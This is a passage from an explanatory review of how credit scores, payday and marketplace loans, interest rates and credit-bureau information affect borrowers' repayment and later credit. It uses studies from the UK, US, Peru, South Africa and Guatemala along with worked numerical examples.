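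*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) describes a 2018 version of the study by Liberman and colleagues. In that account, applying for a loan lowered the scores of successful and unsuccessful applicants alike, and using the loan had no further effect on creditworthiness. Liberman and colleagues had argued in their 2017 draft that an application should matter less than a loan, because fewer than 60 percent of applicants to high-cost lenders go on to borrow, and other lenders cannot tell whether the rest were refused or changed their minds. The published abstract attributes the fall in scores to high-cost credit. There is an input effect either way, but whether it comes from the record of the application or of the loan is less certain than the fall in scores.

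### What the mark means for a scoring model

A credit-scoring model can correctly treat a loan as a sign of higher default risk even if the loan does the borrower no harm. Suppose 1,000 people have identical credit records. Six hundred are financially comfortable and have a 10 percent chance of default. The other 400 are short of money and apply for a high-cost loan, and they have a 20 percent chance of default whether or not they get it. The lender approves 300 of the 400, and who gets approved depends on which officer they happen to see.

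A model fitted to the later outcomes will correctly predict a 20 percent default rate for the 300 borrowers. For the other 700 it will predict 11.4 percent, since 60 comfortable people and 20 refused applicants default. Approval therefore raises an applicant's predicted risk from 11.4 to 20 percent without changing the actual risk. The model is most wrong about the 100 refused applicants, whose risk it greatly underestimates.

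The published finding therefore does not prove that the model was wrong to count the loan, but it does mean that a lender cannot treat the drop in score as a measure of the damage the loan did. The weight the model gives the loan also depends on who borrows. If an advertising campaign persuaded 100 of the comfortable people to take the loan too, 70 of the 400 borrowers would default, or 17.5 percent, and the old model would overstate the borrowers' risk.

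A bank that refuses everyone with a high-cost loan on their record may not notice this error, because it never sees how they would have repaid. This selective labels problem may also explain part of the published result on repayment, because people who cannot get a bank loan cannot default on one.

According to Gathergood and colleagues, many UK lenders do not use the bureau's score in their decisions. They usually apply their own models to the credit record. Borrowers may therefore lose bank credit because banks react to the new entry in that record, while the fall in the bureau's score shows how one model weighs the entry.

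### How the mark can send borrowers back

A borrower who can no longer get a bank loan may return to a high-cost lender when money next runs short. That adds another entry to their credit record and gives banks another reason to refuse them. In the 2017 draft, the average borrower still had more short-term debt a year after applying, even though a typical six-month loan should have ended by then. The number of credit checks for new short-term loans had also risen by about 2.6.

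In the drafts, this process is called both self-reinforcing and self-fulfilling. Self-fulfilling means that the lower score causes more default, which then justifies the score. Other studies have found that worse ratings raise default, but the published result does not support the self-fulfilling claim in this case. Borrowers can become stuck with expensive lenders even if their repayment never gets worse.

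The published abstract keeps the idea of a self-reinforcing stigma. The fall in scores and bank credit is the first half of the loop, and the draft's figures on short-term debt are some evidence for the second half, in which borrowers return to high-cost lenders. The figures do not show how much of the extra borrowing came from bank refusals, since borrowers might also return because the first loan was quick and convenient or because the lender offered a top-up.

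### Payday loans across the whole UK market

Gathergood and colleagues reached a different conclusion about repayment. They used FCA data on almost all UK payday loans from 2012 and 2013, when the average loan was £260 for 17 days and most borrowers applied online. Two of the three economists worked for the FCA at the time.

One study compared first-time applicants who scored just above and just below lenders' own cut-offs, which the applicants did not know. The sample had 735,192 people. Scoring just above the first lender's cut-off raised an applicant's chance of getting a payday loan from any lender within a week by 45 percentage points.

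For the first month or two, the loan slightly reduced borrowers' other debt in default (more than six months behind) and made them less likely to exceed their overdraft limits. Six to twelve months after applying, however, they were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on other credit, an increase of about two-thirds. Other debts in default also rose by 7 percentage points as a share of everything they owed.

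Both studies found lower credit scores. In the payday study the fall was 25.7 points, but Gathergood and colleagues measured it from January 2011 to January 2014, so it combines any direct effect of the loan with the effect of the missed payments that followed.

Differences between the loans may explain some of the disagreement over repayment. Payday borrowers usually had to repay everything within about a month, while the store lender's typical loan lasted six months. Online lenders could also repeatedly try to collect from a borrower's bank account at almost no cost, which could leave the borrower too little money for other bills.

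The store lender had only about 2.3 percent of the market, and Gathergood and colleagues object that its data do not show whether refused applicants got loans elsewhere. If many did, then many people in the comparison group also had high-cost loans, and the study would understate the effects on credit scores and repayment.

The results on mainstream credit are harder to reconcile. Payday borrowers took out more personal loans and held more credit cards, while the store lender's borrowers ended up with less bank credit. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that approval may have encouraged people to apply for cheaper credit, or that other lenders may have approached them, but they cannot tell which from their data. Some borrowers may also have used personal loans to pay off several debts at once, a step that has raised credit scores in some US cases.

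The studies also appear to disagree about poor scorers, but only in Gathergood and colleagues' simpler comparisons across all payday applicants. There they found the worst outcomes among applicants with the lowest scores, though they warn that these estimates are probably biased. Their main results do not conflict with the store lender's, because the two cover different parts of the score range. The payday cut-offs fell in the sixth tenth of applicants, counting from the worst score, so people near them were in the middle of the pool. A score of 400 at the store lender was about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

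The payday study is the better guide to how a typical UK high-cost loan of the time affected repayment. It covers nearly the whole market, and its cut-offs had far more effect on who borrowed than the differences between loan officers did. The 2017 draft's range for the effect on default is wide enough to include harm as large as the payday study found. The store lender's data are better for detecting whether having the loan on a credit file lowers the borrower's score, because the quarterly records show scores falling before repayment had time to get worse.

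A scoring model with one variable for all high-cost loans would give store loans and payday loans the same weight. But some of the missed payments that followed payday loans happened because the person got the loan, whereas the published result suggests that a store loan entry reflects a risk that was already there.

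## When a worse rating or a higher interest rate causes default

When lenders charge risky borrowers more, the larger installments can themselves cause defaults. If this effect is strong enough, a lender can predict a high default rate for a group of borrowers, price the loans to match and turn out to be right, even though a much lower prediction would also have come true if the lender had charged less.

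Estimates of how much a worse rating harms repayment range from very large to too small to measure, and the largest is hard to believe.

### Two prices that both break even

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans to a group of identical borrowers, whose probability of default depends on the interest rate r:

p = 0.02 + 0.5r

Two percent would default even on a free loan, and each extra percentage point of interest adds half a point of default. The lender recovers nothing from defaulters and has to get back $1.05 for every dollar it lends, so it breaks even when

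(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05

Putting the first equation into the second gives 0.5r² − 0.48r + 0.07 = 0. The two solutions are an interest rate of about 18 percent, at which 11 percent of borrowers default, and a rate of about 78 percent, at which 41 percent default.

A lender that predicts 11 percent default will charge 18 percent interest, and 11 percent of its borrowers will default. A lender that predicts 41 percent will charge 78 percent interest, and 41 percent will default. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated and would pass a back-test. The lenders earn the same return, but borrowers pay more than four times as much interest at the higher rate, so calibration is not enough to judge which prediction is better. Average squared error is lower for the 11 percent prediction, but only because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all borrowers do the same thing. The error would be lower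 still at an interest rate where 95 percent of borrowers defaulted, as predicted.

Suppose the lender doesn't know the formula for p. It charges some interest rate, waits a year, and sets the next rate to break even at the default rate it has just seen. The table shows each year's interest rate, with the default rate in parentheses.

| Year | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
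| 1 | 10% (7%) | 50% (27%) | 80% (42%) |
| 2 | 13% (8%) | 44% (24%) | 81% (43%) |
| 3 | 15% (9%) | 38% (21%) | 83% (43%) |
| 6 | 17% (11%) | 26% (15%) | 98% (51%) |
| 9 | 18% (11%) | 20% (12%) | 397% (everyone) |

A lender that starts with any rate below 78 percent ends up at 18 percent, but if it starts above 78 percent, the rate climbs until nobody repays. A rate 1 point above 18 percent falls to about 0.7 points above it the next year, while a rate 1 point above 78 percent rises to about 1.5 points above it.

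A lender is therefore unlikely to stay at the upper price for long, but it may take years to come down from a price in between. The lower price can also disappear. If the lender needs a return of 9 percent instead of 5, it breaks even at an interest rate of 38 percent, with 21 percent of borrowers defaulting. If it needs 10 percent, it can't break even at any interest rate and stops lending to the group.

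### Manso's model of company ratings

*Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) analyzes this kind of feedback for companies. Many companies have debt contracts with rating triggers, which can raise the interest they owe if a rating agency downgrades them. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5 percent of firms reported having such triggers.

In the model, which a 2011 draft by Manso sets out in full, a firm's income fluctuates and its owners stop paying its debts when income falls below a level they choose. A lower rating raises the firm's interest payments, so the owners default sooner, which makes the lower rating accurate. The rating agency is unbiased and aims only to estimate the probability of default correctly, yet several rating policies for the same firm can be accurate. The most lenient of these is best for everyone because it leads to the fewest bankruptcies. In one numerical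 example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10 percent of the firm's assets under the harshest accurate policy and close to zero under the most lenient.

In the model, a firm has only one accurate policy when its income follows a geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process in which percentage changes are unpredictable. The example with two policies assumed income that tends to return to a long-run average. When there are several accurate policies, a small shock can eliminate the lenient one and cause a sudden large downgrade, which the rating industry calls a credit cliff. The invented lender reaches a similar cliff when its required return rises from 9 to 10 percent.

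Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense," Standard & Poor's wrote in a December 2001 report, days after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers. In 2004 the agency republished the report with a correction, accepting that ratings could reflect a firm's exposure to triggers.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) lists bank lending among the documented cases of predictions that change outcomes, citing Manso. But Manso's paper is a theory about companies whose owners choose when to default. A household may instead default because it runs out of money, and data are needed to determine how much a higher rate contributes to that.

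### Higher scores after March 2020

The largest estimate for consumers comes from Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth of the University of Michigan, who studied borrowers on an online lending marketplace. They used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave borrowers of similar risk different FICO scores. A score one standard deviation higher cut the default rate over the following year by 76 percent, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. By that estimate, raising a group's scores by one standard deviation would cut its default rate from 8 percent to about 2 percent.

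This figure can be compared with the whole difference in default rates between people with high and low scores, whatever causes it. In Fair Isaac's 2007 figures, the default rate ranged from about 40 percent for scores below 520 to less than 1 percent for scores of 760 or more. If we take 1 percent for the high-scoring group and assume that typical members of the two groups are 300 points apart, the default rate falls by 76 percent for roughly every 115 points.

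On a marketplace that turns away low scorers, one standard deviation in score is probably well under 115 points. The effect of the score itself would then be larger than the entire gap in default between high and low scorers, even though part of that gap exists because high scorers are better at repaying. This comparison is rough, since the borrowers, the years and probably the definition of default differ. The effect could also be unusually large for people whose higher score just qualified them for a much cheaper loan. Still, 76 percent is hard to accept as a general estimate of a score's effect on default.

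Extra cash may explain part of it. The abstract does not identify the regulation that changed, but in March 2020 Congress suspended payments on federal student loans. *Debt Moratoria* reports that the pause sharply reduced delinquencies and raised credit scores. Among borrowers with delinquent student loans, the median score rose from 501 to 575 during 2020, according to figures in the Star-Telegram. The Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access* estimates that the pause also freed up an average of $280 a month for each borrower in repayment. If the higher scores came from this pause, the extra cash could have reduced default even if no lender had looked at a score. Comparing only people whose payments had stopped would help, but those who had a delinquency erased were in worse trouble beforehand than those who had none.

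The wider experience of student loan borrowers does not suggest an effect this large. FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume* reports that their scores rose during the payment pause, yet they were delinquent on some credit products more often than before the pandemic. When missed payments returned to credit records in early 2025, about two million people with car loans had a student loan delinquency added, and one in five of them lost 100 points or more. Many whose scores fell sharply kept paying their car loans on time, Kelley Blue Book reports from a FICO analysis. This second case is a weak test, because a lower score does not usually change the rate on an existing car loan and mainly makes the next loan more expensive.

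Welch (2025), in *Financial Consequences of Student Loan Delinquency, Default, and Servicer Quality*, uses a cleaner source of variation, the random assignment of student loan borrowers to servicers, which are the companies that collect loan payments. Borrowers assigned to a servicer with a high default rate were about 6 percent more likely to default. Welch found no effect of the assignment on measures of financial distress or access to credit, and the estimates were precise. If a default on the record led to much more default elsewhere, some of it should have appeared in those measures. But the result applies to borrowers who were close enough to default for the servicer to make the difference. Many of them may already have had poor records, in which case another bad mark would change little.

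### Downgrades caused by exchange rates in Peru

Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, studied ratings that worsened for a reason unrelated to the borrower. Banks in Peru must rate every consumer borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) based on how late the payments are, and anyone can look up the ratings. All of a person's banks must adopt the worst rating given by any bank that holds at least 20 percent of that person's debt, a rule meant to keep ratings consistent.

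Between 2001 and 2011, many Peruvians owed money in both soles and US dollars. A borrower might have had 19 percent of his debt in a badly overdue dollar loan and 81 percent in a sol loan from a second bank that he was paying on time. If the dollar rose by about 7 percent against the sol, the overdue loan would pass 20 percent of his debt, and the second bank would have to downgrade him. If the overdue loan had been in soles and the other loan in dollars, the same exchange rate movement would not have led to a downgrade.

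The economists took each person's balances from the previous month and converted them at the new exchange rate, so that payments the borrower made during the month could not affect the comparison. They then compared people whose bad loan came out just above 20 percent with people whose bad loan came out just below. The sample had about 55,000 borrowers, and the two groups did not differ measurably in debts, existing ratings or number of banks.

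The table shows the effect of landing just above 20 percent. All rows except the first are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumer loans, for people who still had a bank | 0% | −32% | −37% |
| Paid off a loan in court collection, for people who had one | +12 | +17 | +20 |
| Had another loan enter court collection, same people | +6 | +9 | +10 |
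| Had any loan in court collection, all borrowers | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Some borrowers seem to have treated the downgrade as a warning and cleared their worst debt. Over time, though, more downgraded borrowers seem to have fallen badly behind on other loans. The increase in the last row is almost 3 percentage points, against an average of 13 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. Downgraded borrowers were also about 4 points more likely to have left the consumer loan market after three years.

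The study is good evidence that a downgrade without new information can change what borrowers do, but the estimated sizes of the effects are doubtful. Landing above 20 percent in the calculation raised the chance of actually being above it by only 13 percentage points, because people also repaid and borrowed during the month. If the rule explains the results, the effects fall on roughly one borrower in eight. Dividing the estimates by that share implies that a borrower actually pushed above 20 percent had about 95 percent less debt after two years and was 21 percentage points more likely to have a loan in court collection after three. Effects that large seem implausible for a downgrade that was statistically detectable for only five months. The estimates also rely on a seventh-degree curve fitted on each side of the cut-off, which can exaggerate a jump.

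It is also unclear whether higher borrowing costs caused the extra delinquency. Peruvian banks must set aside more money against a loan with a worse rating, which gives them a reason to charge more or lend less. Garmaise and Natividad think damage to the borrower's credit history is a better explanation, since lending fell in the second and third years, after the downgrade had faded. They had no data on loan applications, so they cannot tell whether banks refused these borrowers or the borrowers stopped applying.

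### Interest rates set at random

A lender cannot measure how the interest rate affects default by comparing borrowers who pay 30 percent with borrowers who pay 15, because it charged the first group more for being riskier. Setting rates at random removes that problem, but the rate still affects who accepts the loan.

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman separated the two effects in an experiment reported in *Observing Unobservables* (2009). A South African lender mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former clients, each at a randomly chosen interest rate. More than 4,000 people agreed to borrow at the rate in their letter. After they agreed, a randomly chosen group of them learned that they would pay a lower rate.

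With invented default rates, the comparison works like this:

| Rate in the letter | Rate the borrower pays | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% |

Borrowers in the last two rows accepted the same offer, so the 3-point difference is the outcome effect of the higher price. Borrowers in the first two rows paid the same price, so the 2-point difference is a selection effect, meaning the 30 percent offer attracted riskier people.

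Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the loan terms people received affected their repayment, and weaker evidence that higher offered rates attracted riskier borrowers. By their rough estimate, the response to loan terms accounted for 13 to 21 percent of defaults. Those terms included a surprise promise of cheaper future loans for people who repaid on time, so the estimate covers more than the effect of the interest rate. The promise did not make current installments more affordable, so it could only influence people who had some choice about whether to pay.

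*Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2022) uses randomly assigned interest rates at a large US online lender to estimate how loan demand and the lender's costs change with price. It finds that borrowers' private information distorted prices substantially but caused only small welfare losses. Because borrowers knew their rate before accepting, the change in costs combines the selection and outcome effects. A lender setting prices needs this combined figure because it lends only to people who accept its rate, but a regulator who wants to know whether high prices push people into default needs the outcome effect alone.

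### Predicting default at every possible rate

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default at each possible rate. In the invented example, a lender that knew p = 0.02 + 0.5r could calculate the 18 percent rate directly, without years of repricing.

Ordinary loan records are often not enough to determine this formula. Suppose a lender charges 30 percent to everyone with a score of 600 and 15 percent to everyone with a score of 700, and the default rates are 20 and 8 percent. Default might depend only on the score, or it might depend only on the interest rate and equal 0.8 times that rate minus 4 points, which also gives 20 and 8 percent. If the lender charged 15 percent to people scoring 600, their default rate would stay at 20 percent under the first explanation and fall to 8 percent under the second. More loans on the same terms would not show which explanation is right, because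 nobody with a score of 600 would be charged 15 percent.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a fixed formula turns a person's data into a prediction, researchers cannot use past data to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the data behind it. They also calculate the error that results from ignoring this problem. Suppose each point of predicted risk adds α points to actual default risk. A model fitted while one scoring model was in use will then be wrong under a new one by α times the difference between the two scoring models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the new model scores a borrower 4 points riskier, the fitted model will underpredict that borrower's default risk by 2 points.

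They identify three situations in which past data can be enough, provided the lender recorded its predictions. In the first, the predictions contain some randomness, as in the South African experiment. In the second, the lender groups people into bands, so that applicants with scores of 699 and 700 are almost alike but pay different rates. In the third, the old model was more complicated than the real relationship between borrowers' data and default, so its quirks gave different predictions to people with much the same risk. The third situation requires the lender to assume how simple the real relationship is, which would be hard to check.

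Their analysis also assumes that predictions do not change who is in the data. In lending they do, because people turn down expensive offers, so a lender would need to model acceptance as well. A score also affects a borrower through more than the lender's own interest rate. In Peru, the downgrade spread to a person's other banks, and a model that used only one bank's rate would leave out what the others did.

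Even a lender that knows exactly how the interest rate affects default might not choose the lower rate. In the invented example, it earns more than 5 percent at every rate between 18 and 78 percent. Its return is highest, at about 9.5 percent, when it charges 48 percent and 26 percent of borrowers default. The lender therefore has reason to charge 48 percent unless a competitor offers these borrowers a lower rate.

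## Debt-consolidation loans from online lenders and the credit scores they raised

Debt-consolidation loans from online lenders initially raised borrowers' credit scores, whereas the high-cost UK loans lowered them. In the 2010s, US marketplace lenders such as LendingClub and Prosper offered personal loans online, which outside investors funded. About 70 percent of applicants said they wanted to pay off expensive debt. Borrowers' scores rose by an average of 13 to 21 points compared with similar people who did not get a loan, but the gain later faded. Meanwhile, banks raised the credit card limits of many of these borrowers. Researchers broadly agree on these early changes but disagree about whether the loans led to more default.

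### Paying off cards with a new loan

Suppose Marcus owes $7,000 on credit cards with a combined limit of $10,000. He borrows $3,000 from an online lender for three years at 17 percent interest and uses it to pay down the cards. His bank later raises his limit by 3.5 percent, and he gradually starts spending on the cards again.

| | Card balance | Card limit | Utilization | Online loan | Total debt |
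|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | $7,000 | $10,000 | 70% | $0 | $7,000 |
| Just after | $4,000 | $10,000 | 40% | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Nine months later | $7,000 | $10,350 | 68% | $2,400 | $9,400 |

Just after taking out the loan, Marcus owes as much as before, but his credit utilization has fallen by 30 percentage points. In *Marketplace Lending and Consumer Credit Outcomes*, Dore and Mach (2019) estimate that when total debt stays the same, a 10-percentage-point fall in utilization goes with an 8- to 15-point rise in credit score.

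*Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, a draft study by Chava, Paradkar and Zhang, used credit bureau records to follow about a million people who took out a single loan from a large US platform between 2011 and 2016. Before the loan, these borrowers used about 70 percent of their card limits, compared with a national average of 30 percent. In the quarter of the loan, their card balances fell by 47 percent and their scores rose by 19 points. About two months later, banks began raising the limits on borrowers' existing cards. Within nine months card balances were back to their old level, and after a year borrowers owed about 30 percent more in total, excluding mortgages.

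### Comparison with neighbors

Some of these changes might have happened without the loan, so the economists looked for similar people who had not borrowed from the platform. They began with people in each borrower's ZIP code who had applied for bank credit but opened no new account. They kept those whose scores matched the borrower's in each of the three months before the loan, and whose card balances and utilization had followed the same path. They then chose the closest match from this group on income, mortgage debt, total debt and several other measures.

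In one comparison, the online borrowers had also applied to a bank but did not get a loan. In another, the economists compared online borrowers with neighbors who took out a bank installment loan in the same month. The table shows how online borrowers differed from each group of neighbors.

| Outcome for online borrowers | Compared with neighbors who got no bank loan | Compared with neighbors who got a bank loan |
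|---|---|---|
| Card balances, quarter of the loan | −42% | −13% |
| Credit score, quarter of the loan | +20 points | +14 points |
| Card limits, next three months | +3.5% | +1.8% |
| Non-mortgage debt after two years | +27% | +6% |
| Share in default on a card after two years | +1.8 percentage points | +1.3 percentage points |

The draft's abstract reports a 21-point rise in scores and a 96 percent higher likelihood of default. Both figures come from a wider comparison that includes online borrowers who had not applied to a bank. In that comparison, the share of people at least 90 days overdue on a card rose over two years by about 2 percentage points among neighbors and about 4 among borrowers. The 96 percent increase therefore means about two extra defaulters for every 100 borrowers.

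An earlier draft under the same title, by Chava and Paradkar, reported that credit card default a year after the loan was 10 to 13 times its previous level. That figure is misleading because almost nobody was in default on a card just before taking out the loan, and default also rose among the neighbors who never got a loan.

The neighbors with bank loans also paid down their cards, by about 30 percent, and two years later they still owed 19 percent less on the cards than before the loan. Card debt does not always come back after consolidation, so its return among online borrowers may be due more to the borrowers themselves than to the loan.

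*Impact of marketplace lending on consumers' future borrowing capacities and borrowing outcomes* (Chava, Ganduri and colleagues, 2021), the published version, comes closer to that explanation. Its abstract still reports that, in the long run, marketplace borrowers have lower scores and default more than similar applicants for bank loans. The abstract omits the figures of 42 percent, 21 points and 96 percent, which are best treated as draft estimates. According to *Home Is Where Your FinTech Loan Is* (Dubey, 2024), the published findings still include the initial rise in scores.

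In the drafts, the economists argued that borrowers defaulted more because the loan raised their scores, banks lent them more, and they took on too much debt. The published abstract instead emphasizes that marketplace lenders know less about their borrowers than banks do. If so, at least part of the higher default rate is a selection effect, because the platform accepted people whose risk did not show in their records. Di Maggio and Yao (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, also found that online borrowers defaulted more often than neighbors with the same recorded characteristics who borrowed from traditional lenders.

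### Lower delinquency among Prosper borrowers

Dore and Mach, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found the opposite for repayment. They linked 49,695 Prosper applications from 2013 to 2016 to credit records and compared applicants who got a loan with those who did not. Borrowers' scores were 13 points higher in the quarter of the application and 6 points higher a year later. After three years borrowers owed 13 percent more in total, largely because they had more mortgage debt, but the share with any account at least 90 days overdue was 1.8 percentage points lower. The journal version, *Marketplace lending and consumer credit outcomes*, also reports lower delinquency.

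Differences between the borrowers explain part of the disagreement. Prosper required a credit score of at least 640, while 23 percent of the borrowers in the other study scored below 620. According to Dore and Mach, the extra defaults in the 2018 draft came entirely from subprime borrowers. Prosper's minimum score could therefore explain why its loans did not lead to more delinquency, but not why its borrowers did better than people who got no loan.

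The choice of comparison group could produce both results even if the loans had no effect on default. Suppose 10 percent of the applicants an online lender accepts will default, compared with 12 percent of those it rejects and 8 percent of people with the same credit records who applied only to a bank. A study that compared the borrowers with the rejected applicants would find that the loans cut default by 2 percentage points, while a study that compared them with the bank applicants would find that the loans raised it by 2 points.

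Dore and Mach argue that applying for a marketplace loan is a sign of coming financial trouble, because applicants' delinquency rose quickly afterward whether or not they got the loan. Chava and colleagues compared borrowers with neighbors who had applied to a bank and may never have considered a marketplace loan. That comparison probably makes the loans look more harmful than they were.

The Prosper comparison probably errs the other way, because most non-borrowers were probably people whom Prosper had turned away after checking their details. Dore and Mach suggest that the non-borrowers had found better credit elsewhere, since investors had funded 97 percent of their applications and they were more likely than borrowers to open new credit cards. But Balyuk (2019), in *Financial Innovation and Borrowers*, reports that Prosper canceled 30 percent of applications between 2011 and 2015, while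 applicants withdrew only 2.7 percent. Someone whose income Prosper could not verify may be a worse risk than the credit record suggests and would also have trouble getting a mortgage, which might help explain why Prosper borrowers ended up with more mortgage debt.

Missing data could also make Prosper borrowers look better. Dore and Mach used credit records from Equifax, where Prosper loans rarely appeared before late 2015. A borrower who stopped paying Prosper would usually not have counted as delinquent, but a rejected applicant who fell behind on a loan from a finance company probably would have. Dore and Mach added the missing balances to borrowers' total debt, but this does not correct the count of missed payments. They got similar results with another version of the Equifax data, though it includes Prosper loans only from late 2015 onward. The omission matters less if borrowers prioritized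 repaying Prosper, as borrowers in the other study seem to have done with their platform.

The comparison groups and the missing loans could together explain the opposite results on default. Neither study establishes whether the loans increased or reduced it. The rise in scores is much better established, because it appears in both studies and came too soon after the loan to be explained by differences that developed slowly between the groups.

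### Why banks raised card limits

Chava and colleagues argue in their draft that banks raised limits because scores had risen. About two-thirds of the online borrowers reduced their card balances, and their scores rose by nearly 6 percent before their limits began to grow faster. The other third's scores fell, and their limits stopped growing. But a bank can see payments on its own cards, so it might have raised a customer's limit after seeing a $3,000 payoff, without looking at a bureau score.

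The draft's estimates suggest that the score explains only a small part of the increase. In the first three months, scores rose by 3.7 percent and limits by 3.5 percent relative to neighbors who got no bank loan. Among the same people, a 1 percent rise in score went with a rise in limits of only 0.08 percent. At that rate, the higher scores would account for

3.7 × 0.08 ≈ 0.3 percent

of extra credit limit, less than a tenth of the total. The link could be stronger for people whose scores crossed 620 or 680, the usual boundaries between subprime, near-prime and prime lending. Online borrowers were about a third more likely than those neighbors to move up a category.

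Balyuk proposes that banks took the loan itself as a good sign, because another lender had checked the borrower and approved the loan. Among people who applied to Prosper more than once, those who had received a loan had limits on credit cards and similar accounts that were about $1,020, or 2.6 percent, higher. Prosper made a loan only if investors committed at least 70 percent of the amount requested, so Balyuk also compared applicants just above and just below that threshold. Limits rose for those just above it even though they did not pay down their card balances. *FinTech Lending and Bank Credit Access for Consumers* (Balyuk, 2023), the published version of the paper, concludes that score changes and debt refinancing cannot fully explain the extra bank credit.

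This explanation holds only if banks saw the loans. Prosper loans did not appear regularly in the Equifax records until about September 2015, when Balyuk's main data end. But Balyuk used data from Experian, another bureau, and says that Prosper reported its loans to the major bureaus. A bank that relied on Experian may therefore have seen the loan, while one that relied on Equifax would usually have seen only that the customer's card debt had fallen.

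Balyuk found no rise in delinquency either, but this is weak evidence that the loans were harmless. The study could follow up only on borrowers who returned to Prosper, which did not accept applicants with badly damaged credit. In Dore and Mach's data, the scores of people who applied once had fallen by an average of 14 points one year after the application, compared with only 2 points for people who applied more than once.

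The higher limits also explain little of the extra debt. Marcus could have run his cards back up to $7,000 under his old limit of $10,000. On average, limits rose by 3.5 percent in the first three months, while non-mortgage debt was 27 percent higher after two years. The higher limits probably mattered more for subprime borrowers, whose limits grew about 1.3 percent a month faster for up to six months after the loan.

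### Effects that neither lender can see alone

The loan from the online lender changes the data that Marcus's bank uses to score him. The bank then changes the data again by raising his card limit to $10,350, which lowers his utilization even if his balance stays the same.

The online lending platform may see no problem in its own records. In the draft by Chava and colleagues, defaults on credit cards rose after the loan, but defaults on installment loans, the category that includes the platform's loans, barely changed. Marcus would count as a success in a back-test of the platform's model if he kept paying the platform and stopped paying his bank.

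The bank sees the missed card payments but may not connect them to the online loan. If one in fifty of its cardholders took out such a loan, and the loans raised their default rate by 2 percentage points, the bank's overall default rate would rise by only 0.04 points.

The bank's model could still become less accurate for a particular group, such as people whose utilization has just fallen. Suppose the bank fitted its model when people lowered their utilization mainly by saving, and 2 percent of this group went on to default. Later, 300 of every 1,000 people in the group have instead moved their card debt to an online loan, and 5 percent of them default. If the other 700 still default at 2 percent, the bank expects 20 defaults per 1,000 people and gets 15 + 14 = 29. The prediction is wrong whether the loans caused the extra defaults or riskier people chose to take them out. The bank can learn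 from credit records to tell the people who took out loans from those who saved only if the loans appear on those records.

Mortgage lenders may be affected too. In 2015, LendingClub partnered with a network of more than 200 community banks, which sent it their personal loan customers. Dubey found that mortgage lending then grew by nearly 3 percent more in areas where those banks operated than elsewhere, without a rise in mortgage delinquency. The estimates imply about 32 extra mortgages for every three extra LendingClub loans. Better credit scores among LendingClub's customers could hardly produce so many, even if some borrowers refinanced several times, so something else about those areas may have changed.

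A credit bureau that receives reports from both the online lender and the card issuer can see that a new online loan came before a card default, but not whether the loan caused the default.

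## Borrowers who learn that their repayment record is being scored

Borrowers may repay more reliably once they know that future lenders will see how they repaid. Economists have tested this in Guatemala, Malawi and the United States by telling some borrowers about their records or scores, or by making it harder to escape a bad record. Repayment improved in all three countries, though by less than one percentage point in the United States. The gains came mostly from borrowers who had looked fairly risky beforehand. In Malawi, the riskiest borrowers improved so much that a risk score built for the study became almost useless for predicting who would pay late.

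These borrowers changed how they repaid, unlike people who raise their scores without becoming better risks.

### Why a record can make people repay

Suppose Grace owes a lender $100 after the harvest and has the money. A future loan is worth $200 to her, and if she defaults she will lose it only if the lender recognizes her when she next applies. If the chance of that is q, defaulting costs her $200q on average, so she repays if

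200q > 100

Suppose a farmer can repay the $100 she owes, and a future loan is worth $200 to her. Without reliable identity documents, she can default and apply again under another name, so the chance that defaulting loses her the future loan might be 30%. Her expected loss is then $60, so she keeps the $100. If a reliable repayment record raises that chance to 90%, her expected loss is $180, and she repays. Her neighbor, for whom a future loan is worth $500, repays in both cases, and another farmer who has lost his whole crop cannot repay in either. The record changes the behavior only of people who could repay but would otherwise have chosen not to.

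This is an outcome effect that starts before the lender makes its next decision, because Grace is responding to what she expects the lender to do. The South African lender that promised cheaper future loans to borrowers who repaid on time relied on the same motive.

### Guatemala: the lender knew before the borrowers did

Repayment can improve after a credit bureau opens because lenders choose better borrowers or because the same borrowers try harder to repay. *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009) measures the two effects separately in Guatemala, where they began at different times. The figures below come from the 2009 manuscript of the study, which was published in 2010.

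Genesis, a lender to small businesses, connected its 39 branches to a new credit bureau in stages between August 2001 and January 2003 without telling its clients. None of the 184 clients surveyed in mid-2003 knew that lenders were sharing information, so any change in repayment up to then should have come from the lender's choices.

Among new individual borrowers, the share who ran up large late fees fell by 5.6 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent. The share more than two months late did not change measurably. Branches did not join in random order, but the economists found no sign that the order followed earlier trends in repayment. Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick (2007), in *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries*, had also found that arrears fell by about 2 percentage points after branches in Guatemala began using a new information system, and attributed this to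 better screening.

In the second half of 2004, the economists and Genesis ran a training course for groups of borrowers who were jointly responsible for their loans, choosing the groups at random within seven branches. The course explained that late payment to one lender would now make it harder to borrow from others, and that a good record could help. Many groups took the course halfway through a loan, when Genesis had already chosen the borrowers and set the terms, so better repayment on those loans could not have come from screening.

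In groups of two to five people, the share of loans with a late final payment fell by 10 percentage points, from about 20 percent. The estimate compares all the groups that the economists selected, including the more than one third that never attended, with the groups they did not select.

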